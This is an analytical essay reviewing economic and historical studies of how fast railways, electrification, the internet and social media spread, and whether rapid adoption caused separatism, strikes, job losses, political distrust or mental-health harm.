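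A team of political scientists studied ethnic minorities in continental Europe between 1816 and 1945. They mapped where each group lived and recorded when the first railway entered its territory, so $A_{it}$ changes from 0 to 1 in that year. They looked for three signs of separatism: a first organised demand for autonomy or independence, the start of a separatist civil war, and a successful secession.

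In an average year, about 1.1 percent of minority territories showed one of these signs. The first railway raised the yearly chance by about 1.5 percentage points, more than doubling the typical risk. Governments might have built lines towards places that were already restless, which would make the link misleading. To check, the political scientists simulated where each country would have laid its track if the only goal had been to connect as many people as possible. When they used the simulated lines to predict the real ones, the estimated effect was similar or larger.

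The proposed explanation is that a railway quickly helps local activists meet and spread their ideas, while schools, trade and migration take decades to build loyalty to the national state. This resembles Polanyi's argument, with national integration as the slow adjustment. Railways that improved connections within a minority's territory raised the risk of separatism, while those that shortened travel to the national capital lowered it. The effect on separatism was largest among large minorities and in poorer states that struggled to raise taxes, such as the Russian and Ottoman empires.

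These results do not show that building more slowly would have reduced the risk. The main measure records only whether a group's territory had a railway, so one short line counts the same as a dense network built in five years. The effect also appeared immediately, grew for about 35 years and began to fade only after about 50, which does not look like a brief shock. A government worried about separatism might have reduced the risk more by building the line to the capital first than by building the same lines more slowly.

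*Transportation Technology, Individual Mobility and Social Mobilisation* (Melander, 2020) covers 2,277 Swedish municipalities from 1881 to 1910, when the railway network grew from 6,000 to 14,000 kilometres. Temperance societies, free churches, trade unions and left-wing parties spread at the same time, and by 1910 they had about 700,000 members in a population of 5.5 million. In this study, $A_{it}$ is the distance from a municipality's main settlement to the nearest railway in the previous year.

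The authorities may have steered lines away from troublesome places, so Melander predicted each municipality's distance from a real railway using its distance from hypothetical routes. He took these routes from two national railway plans from the 1840s and 1850s, and from straight lines between the plans' main destinations. The first plan's proposer could not raise enough money to start building, and parliament rejected the second plan, but both still influenced where companies and the state later built.

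By his estimate, doubling the distance to the railway made a municipality 9 percentage points less likely to have any of these movements, compared with an average of 51 percent. But his equation uses a logarithmic scale, on which doubling the distance lowers the likelihood by closer to 6 points. Better railway access accounts for about a tenth of the movements' spread over the period. Movements also grew where more passengers arrived, but not where more freight did, which suggests that travelling preachers and organisers mattered more than local economic growth.

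Melander measures how close the railway was in a given year, which is more detailed than a yes or no but doesn't show how quickly the railway had approached.

The Swedish result is also probably not a harm. These movements campaigned for wider voting rights, and places with more members later had higher turnout and fewer industrial conflicts. In eastern Europe, organisation more often ended in war. Being able to travel and meet had very different consequences depending on whether people could pursue their demands through existing institutions.

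### Disease

Better transport spread infections. Economic historians have found that men born in well-connected rural American counties between 1820 and 1847, when canals and steamboats mattered more than railroads, grew up shorter than men from more isolated ones. Adult height is a rough measure of childhood health, and much of the difference seems to be explained by denser settlement, where infections pass easily between people. In late nineteenth-century Japan, death rates rose in districts that gained a railway, mostly because of infectious disease.

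Slower building could plausibly have saved some of these lives. Few towns had clean water or good sewers when their first trains arrived, and doctors did not widely accept that germs cause disease until late in the century, so a town that joined the network in 1900 could protect itself better than one that joined in 1850. But these studies, too, compare places by how well connected they were, so they cannot show whether a quick change was worse than a gradual one.

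Delays in building railways could also cause deaths. In colonial India, a failed harvest killed far fewer people in districts with a railway, because traders could bring in grain from elsewhere. Slower building there would have left more districts exposed to famine.

### Native American land

Native Americans suffered some of the worst losses connected with the railroads. Trains carried soldiers and settlers west and bison hides east, and the hide trade helped hunters destroy the herds Plains peoples depended on. In the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, which chartered the first transcontinental line, Congress promised to end Native ownership of land along the route "as rapidly as may be". Faster building brought these losses sooner, and a delay of even ten or twenty years would have mattered a great deal to the people living there.

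However, the dispossession of Native Americans did not depend on railroads. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, when the country had fewer than a hundred miles of track. Under that policy, the army drove the Cherokee from the Southeast in 1838, and thousands died. Native Americans also kept losing land after the railroad building booms. In 1887 Congress began dividing reservations into individual plots and opening much of the remaining land to outsiders. By 1934 Native Americans had lost nearly two-thirds of the land they held in 1887.

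Political power explains this history better than the speed of railroad building does. Most Native Americans could not vote, and many did not become citizens until 1924. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break its treaties with them. Polanyi's case for delay depends on a government that wants displaced people to recover. The United States government was itself taking the land, so a slower railroad would have postponed much of the loss without giving Native Americans the means to prevent it. They never got most of the land back.

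## Electrification

Early twentieth-century Sweden is a good place to look for harm from a technology's fast spread because it connected its countryside to electric power very quickly. Fewer than 5 percent of its parishes were on a grid in 1906, and more than 40 percent were by 1916. Strikes also became more common, rising from 803 between 1901 and 1905 to 2,336 between 1916 and 1920.

### Strikes along the Western Line

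*More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) tested whether the new grid contributed to the strikes. Growing industrial towns might have wanted electricity early and had more strikes anyway, so the study focused on parishes that got power because of their location. The Swedish state opened a large hydropower plant at Olidan in the west in 1908 and another at Älvkarleby in the east by 1916. It chose the sites mainly for their waterfalls and planned from the start to join them with a power line, the Western Line. Of the 2,470 parishes in the study, 192 were on this part of the grid, within 60 kilometres of a straight line between the plants. Before they had power, these parishes were similar to the others in size, occupations and number of strikes.

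Leaving out some control variables, the equation is

$100\,\ln(1 + S_{it}) = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \theta_{jt} + \beta W_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$

Here $S_{it}$ is the number of strikes in parish $i$ in the four years after each map of the grid (1906, 1911 and 1916), and $W_{it}$ is 1 if the parish was on the Western Line by then and 0 otherwise. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_t$ serve the same purpose as in the railway studies, and $\theta_{jt}$ accounts for changes specific to each county $j$. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much more the number of strikes rose in newly connected parishes than elsewhere. Economists call this approach difference-in-differences.

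The estimate of $\beta$ was about 11, which means that one plus the number of strikes rose by about 11 percent. Most parishes had no strikes in a typical period, so the number of strikes rose by a larger percentage. The table converts the estimates into strikes per parish, with starting averages from an earlier version of the paper, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2019).

| Kind of strike | Average per parish around 1900 | Approximate increase on the Western Line |
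|---|---|---|
| All strikes | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Offensive (for higher wages) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Defensive (against wage cuts or layoffs) | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Strikes had not been rising unusually fast in these parishes before they got electricity. Afterwards, most of the extra strikes were demands for higher wages, and only two strikes in the whole dataset might have been attempts to block new technology. Strikes became more common in industry and services but not detectably in farming, and the increase came in parishes that were already fairly industrial. Employers in connected parishes also needed more workers. By 1910 their labour force had grown about 11 percent more than elsewhere, and agriculture's share of the population had fallen by 2.3 percentage points.

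Molinder and colleagues conclude that electricity strengthened workers' bargaining position. Firms with plenty of orders could afford to pay more, and firms that had invested in electric machinery lost more when it stood idle. On this account, electrifying an area quickly brought more conflict, but the workers who started it were mostly not the ones losing their jobs.

The split between offensive and defensive strikes is weaker evidence for this than it looks, and the difference between industry and farming is more persuasive. Defensive strikes had been so rare that the extra 0.03 per parish nearly doubled them, and offensive strikes rose by a similar proportion. Electrification seems to have increased both kinds of dispute, and offensive strikes account for most of the total partly because they were already more common.

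It is also puzzling that other power lines had no detectable effect on strikes, although they served about 800 parishes by 1916. Molinder and colleagues trust the Western Line estimate more because other places may have got electricity for reasons related to their local economies. But the Western Line result could also reflect something particular to that region, or to the large, steady supply from the state's plants.

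### Whether the strikes were a harm

During a strike, workers lose wages and firms lose output, but some Swedish disputes did much more harm. In 1908 a bomb exploded on a ship housing British strikebreakers in Malmö. The following year more than 300,000 workers joined a general strike. They lost, and many unions were weak for years afterwards. Both events show how much harm labour conflict could do, although neither was a result of the power grid.

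However, workers can also use a strike for higher pay to claim a share of the earnings from a new technology. If they win, they may be better off than if they had not struck. The only transition harm from offensive strikes is therefore the wages, output and safety lost during the stoppage, and the Swedish study does not compare those losses with the raises workers won. Defensive strikes are a clearer sign of harm, because the workers already faced a pay cut or a layoff.

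Strike records also miss people who were hurt but could not organise. A three-horsepower electric motor cost about 420 kronor, less than an unskilled labourer's yearly wage, and a farmer could use it to thresh, clean and crush grain. Farm labourers had good reason to worry about such machines, but they had no lasting national union until 1918 and little hope of winning a strike. A labourer who lost his job and left the parish would not appear in the data, so the lack of farm strikes is weak evidence that farm workers were not harmed.

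Some pay disputes may also have been complaints about the technology. Molinder and colleagues mention that electric lathes could run twice as fast as the older machines, which increased the risk of injury and forced firms to renegotiate piece rates, the payment for each item made. Workers who objected to the new pace might well have struck for more money, and the statistics would have recorded this as an offensive strike.

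### Norwegian waterfalls

Norwegian censuses make it possible to follow individual workers, and the country electrified very fast. Electricity supplied 5.8 percent of the energy used in manufacturing in 1905 and 79.8 percent in 1920. Engineers could not yet send power far, so new fertiliser, aluminium and steel factories opened near waterfalls, often in remote farming districts.

Leknes and Modalsli (2020), in *Who Benefited from Industrialization?*, studied 455 rural municipalities between 1891 and 1920, of which 74 had a hydropower plant by the end. Investors might have preferred districts that were already doing well, so Leknes and Modalsli also predicted where plants would go using only the local rivers. They measured each municipality's potential as

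$H_m = \dfrac{\sum_v v\,R_{vm}}{A_m}$

where $R_{vm}$ is the length of river with water flow $v$ that runs down slopes of at least 4 degrees, and $A_m$ is the municipality's area. Steep, full rivers made a plant more likely but should not otherwise have affected how local jobs changed. Before 1900, when hardly any plants existed, municipalities with such rivers were not changing differently from the rest.

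| Outcome where a plant opened | Direct comparison | Using river potential |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the labour force | +14% | no clear change |
| Manufacturing's share of workers | +2.7 points | +4.4 points, imprecise |
| Share in farming, fishing and forestry | −4.1 points | −4.0 points, imprecise |
| Unskilled worker's chance of moving up, 1900–1910 | +5 points | +14 points |

The last row counts unskilled manual workers who had moved into skilled or white-collar jobs ten years later. Skilled manual workers earned about 80 percent more than unskilled ones, so this was a substantial improvement. Sons of unskilled workers gained even more in the direct comparison, where their chance of doing better than their fathers was 11 points higher. Leknes and Modalsli found no decisive evidence that any skill group was systematically left behind.

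These results suggest that fast electrification helped many of the people most at risk from it. But Leknes and Modalsli could trace only 44 percent of men over 25 from one census to the next. Many Norwegians were emigrating to the United States, and any who left after losing farm work would have dropped out of the study. Norway's labour movement also became unusually radical in the same period, despite the better jobs.

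### American factories and farms

American findings are more mixed. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) used records of manufacturing industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Industries that had needed a lot of power in 1890 stood to gain most from electricity, and counties within 70 kilometres of a hydropower plant could get it cheaply. They therefore tested whether the gap between these industries and others widened more in counties near a plant.

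Electrification raised output per worker, because output grew faster than employment. Firms hired more people as they electrified where firms had been small in 1890. Where firms had been large, they produced more per worker without clearly hiring more, and they relied less on mid-skilled workers. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less competition and could keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices and selling more. They judge that electricity created more factory jobs than it destroyed, but that the new jobs paid less on balance. Craftsmen lost ground to less skilled production workers.

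In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) studied cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Damron compared changes at mills that switched to electricity with changes at mills that had not. Electrified mills produced about 10 percent more per worker. They did not significantly change the number of people they employed, so the typical mill apparently did not lay off many people. They raised the wages of their best-paid men by about 4.5 percent and of their best-paid women by about 3.5 percent, while the lowest wages, those of the least skilled workers, stayed the same.

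The clearest evidence of job losses comes from the Great Depression. Morin's *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption* follows 630 concrete plants that operated in both 1929 and 1935. Electricity prices fell faster in states that burned coal for power, because coal plants were becoming more efficient, while hydropower plants already captured about 90 percent of the energy in falling water. Concrete is expensive to move, so these firms had to be near their customers and could not choose the state with the cheapest power. Morin estimates that cheaper electricity explains 15 percent of the fall in the plants' employment and finds no effect on output. These job losses were larger in counties where the Depression was more severe.

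American industry had been adopting electricity for more than thirty years by then, so a slow start did not protect these workers. The largest group, 37 percent, were labourers. Unskilled manual workers can often find similar work elsewhere, but few other employers were hiring. Even before the crash, a survey of more than 700 recently laid-off workers in Baltimore, Chicago and Worcester had found that they struggled to get new jobs.

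Studies of farming disagree about whether electricity drew people off the land. In *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, Gaggl, Gray and colleagues used the potential for hydropower to estimate the effect of new high-voltage lines between 1910 and 1940. In the average county, the lines raised the share of working men who operated machines by 3.5 percentage points and lowered the share who farmed by 2.9 points, more than a quarter of the total decline in farmers. But Kitchens and Fishback found that extending the grid into rural areas in the 1930s made farms more productive, so farmers looked for outside work less often. Lewis and Severnini found that rural electrification between 1930 and 1960 increased farm employment.

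The difference may depend on which places got power. Only about 10 percent of American farms had electricity by 1930, so the early lines mostly served towns and factories, which offered farmers other work. Later lines reached the farms themselves and made staying more worthwhile. Farmers who left for a better factory job were not necessarily harmed, and these studies do not show how many left because they had no choice.

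### Why factories took decades to change

American factories got less than 10 percent of their power from electricity in 1900 and almost 80 percent in 1930. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation for this slow spread. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept this layout and gained little.

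The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Materials no longer had to travel back and forth across the building. This saved a lot of labour, since by one estimate from 1934, moving materials took more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. But an owner had to redesign the factory, and often build a new one, to get these savings. Someone with a sound building and a working steam engine had good reason to wait until both wore out. In David's account, this is why the big rise in productivity came only in the 1920s.

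Damron's results partly support the argument that the need to redesign factories slowed electrification. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water power. But Damron also found that companies with more capital and factories within 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant were more likely to electrify, so redesign was not the only obstacle.

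Fiszbein and colleagues disagree with David more directly. They found that industries that used a lot of power and were near hydropower plants were already pulling ahead by 1900, and had gained about 11 percent in output per worker by 1920. When they compared industries nationally, ignoring location, the gains appeared only in 1930, as David's account would predict. They conclude that factories could reorganise quickly once they had cheap power, but most had to wait for it. Location probably explains much of the national delay, while the cost of redesign helps explain why older plants gained less than new ones.

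### Slow spread or easy jobs

Whatever its cause, the delay could have softened the transition by spreading job losses over thirty years, in which case places that electrified faster should have suffered more. Assuming that electricity would eventually have supplied all factory power, the logistic formula gives a 10-to-90 time of about 37 years for American manufacturing and about 16 for Norwegian manufacturing. Yet Norway's unskilled workers were more likely to move up where the power plants opened. Swedish parishes on the Western Line gained workers, as did many industries near American hydropower plants.

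This is inconclusive evidence against the idea that slowness was essential. Norway's factories boomed partly because the First World War raised demand for their products, and many were new, so they had no existing workforce to displace. Fast local change may also be easier to absorb than fast national change. A craftsman who lost his job in a county with cheap hydropower could look for work in a county that still ran on steam. In Levy Yeyati's model, the danger comes when many people join the queue at once, which a few fast-changing counties would not cause.

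A technology can also spread slowly across a country while changing each workplace abruptly. North Carolina's mills took about twenty years to electrify, but workers experienced the change only when their own mill rearranged its machines. The slow spread would have helped them mainly because mills that had not yet changed still had jobs that required the old skills.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey offers the rival explanation that electrification went fairly peacefully, with little of the machine-breaking of earlier decades, because it created many good jobs that were easy to learn. The Norwegian results fit this well, since unskilled workers moved up within ten years, probably with training on the job. In Sweden, the jobs that grew fastest as a share of the total required medium skills. Frey's explanation also fits Adão and colleagues' finding that Americans of all ages moved readily into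 factory work after 1900. However, the American evidence that new factory jobs paid less suggests that they were easy to learn but not always good. The experience of concrete workers in the 1930s also suggests that similar skills help little when nobody is hiring.

Electrification spread slowly in the United States at a time when easy jobs were available, so researchers cannot tell from its history which mattered more. They would need to compare places that offered similar jobs but electrified at different speeds, such as two counties with the same mix of cotton mills and machine shops. If slow spread protected people, craftsmen and labourers displaced in the faster county should have spent longer without work and earned less years later. They should have recovered about equally well in both counties if the supply of easy jobs protected them.

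None of these studies makes that comparison. The Swedish maps show whether a parish had a power line but not how much electricity its firms used, and Fiszbein and colleagues have full figures for electricity use by county and industry only for 1920. Damron's reports list each mill's power sources over two decades, which might be enough to measure speed, but they don't record what happened to workers who left. Researchers could come closer to making the comparison by combining factory records like Damron's with censuses that follow individuals, as the Norwegian ones do.

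## The internet

Any effect of speed should be easier to detect with the internet than with electrification. Phone companies and governments recorded each year what share of people in each area could get a connection, and coverage grew much faster in some areas than in others. Once people had access, they also took up new services quickly. The share of American adults who used social media rose from 5 percent in 2005 to 79 percent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). Electricity spread through American homes much more slowly.

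### Jobs and wages

In the late 1990s Norway's parliament decided to bring broadband to every part of the country at a uniform price. Funds were limited and engineers had to work around mountains and fjords, so some municipalities got broadband years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) used these differences to estimate how broadband affected workers with different amounts of schooling between 2001 and 2007. It measured the share of each municipality's households that could get a connection, so its estimates reflect both when broadband arrived and how many households it reached.

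| Workers | Change in hourly wages, from no coverage to full coverage | Change in employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| College or university degree | +2.0% | +2.3 points |
| High school diploma only | no clear change | no clear change |
| No high school diploma | −1.1% | no clear change |

Akerman and colleagues think broadband helped people who solve problems and handle information, and took over some of the routine tasks that less educated people did. Employers kept most of the gain at first, and only about a fifth of the rise in graduates' productivity went into their pay.

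A 1 percent pay cut is a small but real loss for people who already earned the least. But the averages could hide larger losses. If one clerk lost a good job and took a worse one while another got a raise, the average for their level of schooling might not change.

In Africa, fast internet depended on undersea cables from Europe, which reached the coast gradually. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, used the cables' arrival dates and maps of the network on land to estimate the effects of fast internet's arrival. Across 12 countries, employment rates rose where fast internet became available, with little sign that the jobs had moved from other places. Less educated workers gained too, but not as much. An earlier version, *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Skilled Job Creation in Africa*, had reported that unskilled jobs decreased but skilled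 jobs increased by more. The difference matters because people who lose unskilled jobs can suffer even when total employment rises.

Neither study found anything like mass displacement, which fits the low occupational churn in the United States while the internet was spreading there. As with computers, though, this may only mean that the internet was never going to displace many people.

### Trust in government

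Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, matched maps of 3G coverage to surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They used the same kind of equation as the railway studies and measured access by the share of a region's population that had coverage. Their study therefore uses differences in both arrival and intensity.

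3G mobile internet coverage rose by 39 percentage points in the average region. This lowered the share of people with confidence in their national government by an estimated 2.5 points, from an average of 51 percent. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts, had no such effect. 3G also did not change people's confidence in the local police, whose work they could judge without the internet.

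Much of this loss of trust may have been justified. It occurred only in countries that did not censor the internet, and it was larger where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. Corruption scandals also changed opinions more in regions with 3G coverage. Citizens who stop trusting a corrupt government have learned something useful, even if politics becomes less stable.

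Election results in 33 European democracies are harder to explain this way. Guriev and colleagues estimate that a decade of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points and raised that of right-wing populists by 4.6 points and left-wing populists by 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing, although voters who had only learned that their government was corrupt could have switched to them too. False stories may have contributed, but Guriev and colleagues had no data to test this.

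Hate crimes are a clearer harm. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) cites research that found social media use made these crimes more common. The research looked at the spread of Twitter and of VK, a Russian social network.

### Polarisation among people who seldom go online

The growth of political polarisation in the United States seems to contradict these results, but Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) concluded in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* that the internet explained only a small share of the increase. They combined eight measures of polarisation into an index and compared groups that used the internet to different degrees. Between 1996 and 2016, polarisation grew more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who were much more likely to be online.

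Both findings can be right, because people can lose confidence in their government without becoming more hostile to the other party's supporters. The two teams also asked different questions. Guriev and colleagues asked whether mobile internet had any effect, while Boxell and colleagues asked whether the internet could explain most of a large change, and something can have an effect without being the main cause.

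The internet may also not change its heaviest users the most. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G had a weaker effect on young people, and twice as large an effect on people without internet at home as on people with it. If Americans responded the same way, a comparison of young and old would miss part of the effect.

Older people could also have felt the effects indirectly. In a Cato Institute brief, Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that the internet might polarise the young, and politicians and news outlets might then take more extreme positions that reach everyone. They think these indirect effects would have to be quite large for the internet to be the main cause.

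### Sudden and gradual coverage

None of the studies reviewed here estimates whether places that moved quickly from low to high internet use suffered more than places that moved slowly. The coverage records would allow a test. A researcher could add one term to the usual equation:

$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta A_{it} + \delta\,(A_{it} - A_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$

Here $A_{it}$ is the share of people in place $i$ with coverage in year $t$, and $\beta$ is the effect of that level of coverage. The new coefficient, $\delta$, is the extra effect of a large increase since the year before. Suppose two regions both have 80 percent coverage, but a year ago the first had 10 percent and the second had 70. If sudden change does additional harm, the first should be worse off.

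Lightning damages mobile equipment, so networks expanded more slowly in regions with frequent strikes. These differences in speed might make it possible to test whether speed predicts harm. However, Guriev and colleagues used lightning only to predict a region's coverage in a given year and did not estimate a separate effect of speed.

They came closest to testing whether speed matters when they examined 452 regions where coverage rose by more than 50 percentage points in a single year, with an average rise of 76 points. Approval of the government in these regions fell by roughly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Their estimate for all regions, including many where coverage grew gradually, implies a fall of 4.3 points for a 76-point increase in coverage. A sudden increase therefore seems to have reduced trust about as much as a gradual increase of the same size.

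This is weak evidence against an effect of speed. Only 219 of the regions had surveys from both before and after the jump, and the estimate for all regions includes the ones that jumped. People also still had to buy smartphones, so use may have risen gradually even where network coverage appeared within a year.

Akerman and colleagues compared pay in Norwegian municipalities before and after the year when each one's broadband coverage grew fastest. The pay gap between graduates and other workers widened after that year, but they did not check whether it widened more where coverage had grown most abruptly.

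### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The most disputed harm is to young people's mental health. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent. Social media spread in the same period, but so did many other things, so the timing alone can't show what caused the increase.

Facebook's early history provides a better test. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and added other colleges in stages until September 2006, when anyone could join. Braghieri and colleagues collected the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges and matched them to 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. They compared changes in mental health at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

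Facebook's arrival worsened students' scores on an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to the number of students with depression rising from 25 in every hundred to about 27. The harm grew the longer students were exposed, and was greatest among those whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness.

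Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. They calculate that, under strong assumptions, Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

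The researcher Dean Eckles, who had worked for Facebook and Twitter, questioned the comparison in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). For privacy reasons, the survey's owners would not identify individual colleges, so Braghieri and colleagues had to sort them into four groups by the semester in which Facebook arrived. The first group included elite universities such as Harvard and Duke, and the last included many community colleges. Students in the first group had worse mental health before Facebook existed, and the gap was about as large as Facebook's estimated effect.

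The result depends on both of those groups. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which could easily be due to chance. Dropping the last group instead also leaves the estimate too uncertain to rule out chance. The main estimate therefore assumes that mental health at Harvard and at community colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

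Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group removes the students with the longest exposure and the highest risk, so the estimate should shrink. Eckles answered that if those students were at higher risk, that was more reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same trend as everyone else's without Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college who had different lengths of exposure to Facebook. That comparison avoids the problem, though Eckles notes that it has other weaknesses.

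Early Facebook probably harmed some students, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The study compares students by when Facebook arrived at their college and how long they were exposed to it. It can't show whether the speed of adoption mattered, because students took up the site rapidly wherever it opened, leaving no slow-adopting college for comparison.

### Recent evidence on adolescents

Newer studies mostly vary how much time people spend on social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. People asked to cut down or stop had fewer symptoms of depression than people who carried on, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

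The participants knew what they had been asked to do, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Most experiments in this field have also studied adults and changed the habits of one person at a time. A teenager who quits social media may miss out on what friends are doing, which may not happen if the friends quit too. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* describes a trial intended to test this by assigning 80 whole groups of friends aged 13 to 24 to cut down or carry on as before.

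*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, published in 2026, followed 1,195 children in Melbourne. About six more in every hundred had high depressive symptoms a year later if they used social media for over two hours a day than if they used it for under an hour. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the children, but something they did not measure may have led some children both to spend more time online and to become depressed.

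Other research finds little or no link between social media use and poor mental health. *The Association Between Frequency of Social Media Use, Wellbeing, and Depressive Symptoms* describes seven earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Six found correlations between 0.05 and 0.17, so differences in social media use would account for at most about 3 percent of the differences in people's mental health. The seventh mostly found no relationship. Researchers who followed children from age 10 to 16 also found no link between changes in a child's use and that child's symptoms. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, report that broad reviews have found only small associations.

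Social media could seriously harm a minority even if its average effect is small, and the Facebook and Melbourne studies both found larger effects in some groups. But the recent evidence does not support the view that social media has damaged most adolescents' mental health.

### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and their parents to study the effects. *Early days, early insights*, which reports the first results, compares children aged 10 to 15 before the limit took effect and three months after.

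| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the limit | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
| Used a restricted platform | 86% | 81% |
| Used social media at least daily | 61% | 58% |

About half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had not checked their age. Children used messaging services and played online games more often than before, but sport, time with family and friends, and signs of problematic internet use changed very little. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from one in four to one in three.

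A smaller study by the University of Newcastle in Australia had similar results. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of the under-16s in the study still used restricted platforms after three months.

The limit has reduced social media use too little to show whether using it less would improve adolescents' mental health. eSafety plans to publish further findings, including some on mental health, through 2027 and 2028. Because the government is restricting a technology that most children already use, even those findings won't show what would have happened if social media had spread more slowly. The eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, described the task as "unwinding 20 years of social media entrenchment", in a post quoted by Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact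 so far*.

### Harm that took years to detect

Governments count the unemployed every month, so they would have noticed quickly if the internet had put millions of people out of work. They had no comparable measure of how social media affected its users. Braghieri and colleagues published their results on Facebook's effects in 2022, eighteen years after the site opened at Harvard, and researchers still disagree about them.

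Such a delay can do more harm when a technology spreads fast. Suppose researchers start studying a technology when it has reached 5 percent of its eventual users, and they need ten years to establish a harm. If the technology takes ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent of eventual use, about 81 percent of eventual users will have adopted it by the time the results arrive. If it takes forty years, only 14 percent will have. Even if the technology harms each user equally in both cases, most people in the slower case could hear the warning before they started using it.

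Fast spread can also leave researchers without evidence of a technology's effects. Students signed up for Facebook quickly once it reached their college, but it took two and a half years to expand in stages, so researchers could compare colleges that had it with colleges still waiting. The expansion was staged partly because Facebook's founders feared that too many users would crash the site, as had happened to an earlier network called Friendster. If Facebook had opened everywhere on the same day, researchers could not have made this comparison.

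However, most of the eighteen-year delay had other causes. The survey answers and launch dates that Braghieri and colleagues needed already existed by the end of the 2000s. Part of the problem was the usual statistical method, which partly compared colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges that already had it. If students' mental health was still getting worse at the earlier colleges, this comparison would hide some of the harm. The economist Scott Cunningham, whom Eckles quotes, points out that a study using that method five years earlier would have found no effect. A slower launch would not have produced better statistical methods, and fewer users might have meant less interest in looking for harm.

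The internet's effects also changed after people had adopted it. Guriev and colleagues describe research from Germany, Britain and Italy which found that early broadband reduced voter turnout without much helping any party. In Italy, broadband began to help the populist Five Star Movement only after social media became popular around 2008. Even an accurate evaluation completed in 2007 could have missed this effect. Braghieri and colleagues studied a version of Facebook that had no news feed, and the product had changed greatly by the time they published their results.

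## Countries and districts that industrialised at different speeds

Historians and political scientists have compared fast and slow change more directly than the studies of single technologies do, but they have studied industrialisation as a whole, which combines many technologies. They have usually judged the results by political unrest, such as riots, revolutions and votes for revolutionary parties.

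### Norway, Sweden and Denmark

The labour movements of the three Scandinavian countries had common origins but differed widely in their politics by the end of the First World War. In Norway, radicals took over the Labour Party in 1918, and a year later it joined the Communist International, the Moscow-led alliance of revolutionary parties. Denmark's revolutionary socialists had hardly any influence. Sweden's movement had split, with the revolutionaries in the smaller party.

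The Norwegian historian Edvard Bull (1922), in *Arbetarrörelsens utveckling i de tre nordiska länderna 1914-20*, attributed the differences between the Danish, Swedish and Norwegian labour movements partly to the pace of industrialisation. Denmark depended mainly on farming, and in 1906 more than half of its workers in crafts and industry were in firms with fewer than ten workers. Sweden had an old mining industry and a working class with its own traditions. In Norway, companies began building large factories beside waterfalls around 1905 and created a new working class within half a generation. Bull thought these workers were open to revolutionary ideas because they had suddenly left an old farming society, had no tradition of organised labour and faced rich companies. He stressed the role of construction workers, who moved from site to site and were less tied to a home and family than most.

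The American economist Walter Galenson later made almost the same argument. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset drew from it the general rule that rapid industrialisation produces more extreme workers' movements. Scholars now call this the Bull-Galenson hypothesis.

Three countries are very few to base a general rule on, and Norway may not have been the fastest of them. Sweden industrialised fastest in this period by most indicators, according to *Økonomisk struktur og korporativ dominans* (Heidar, 1976). If so, the fastest country had the labour movement that fell between the other two.

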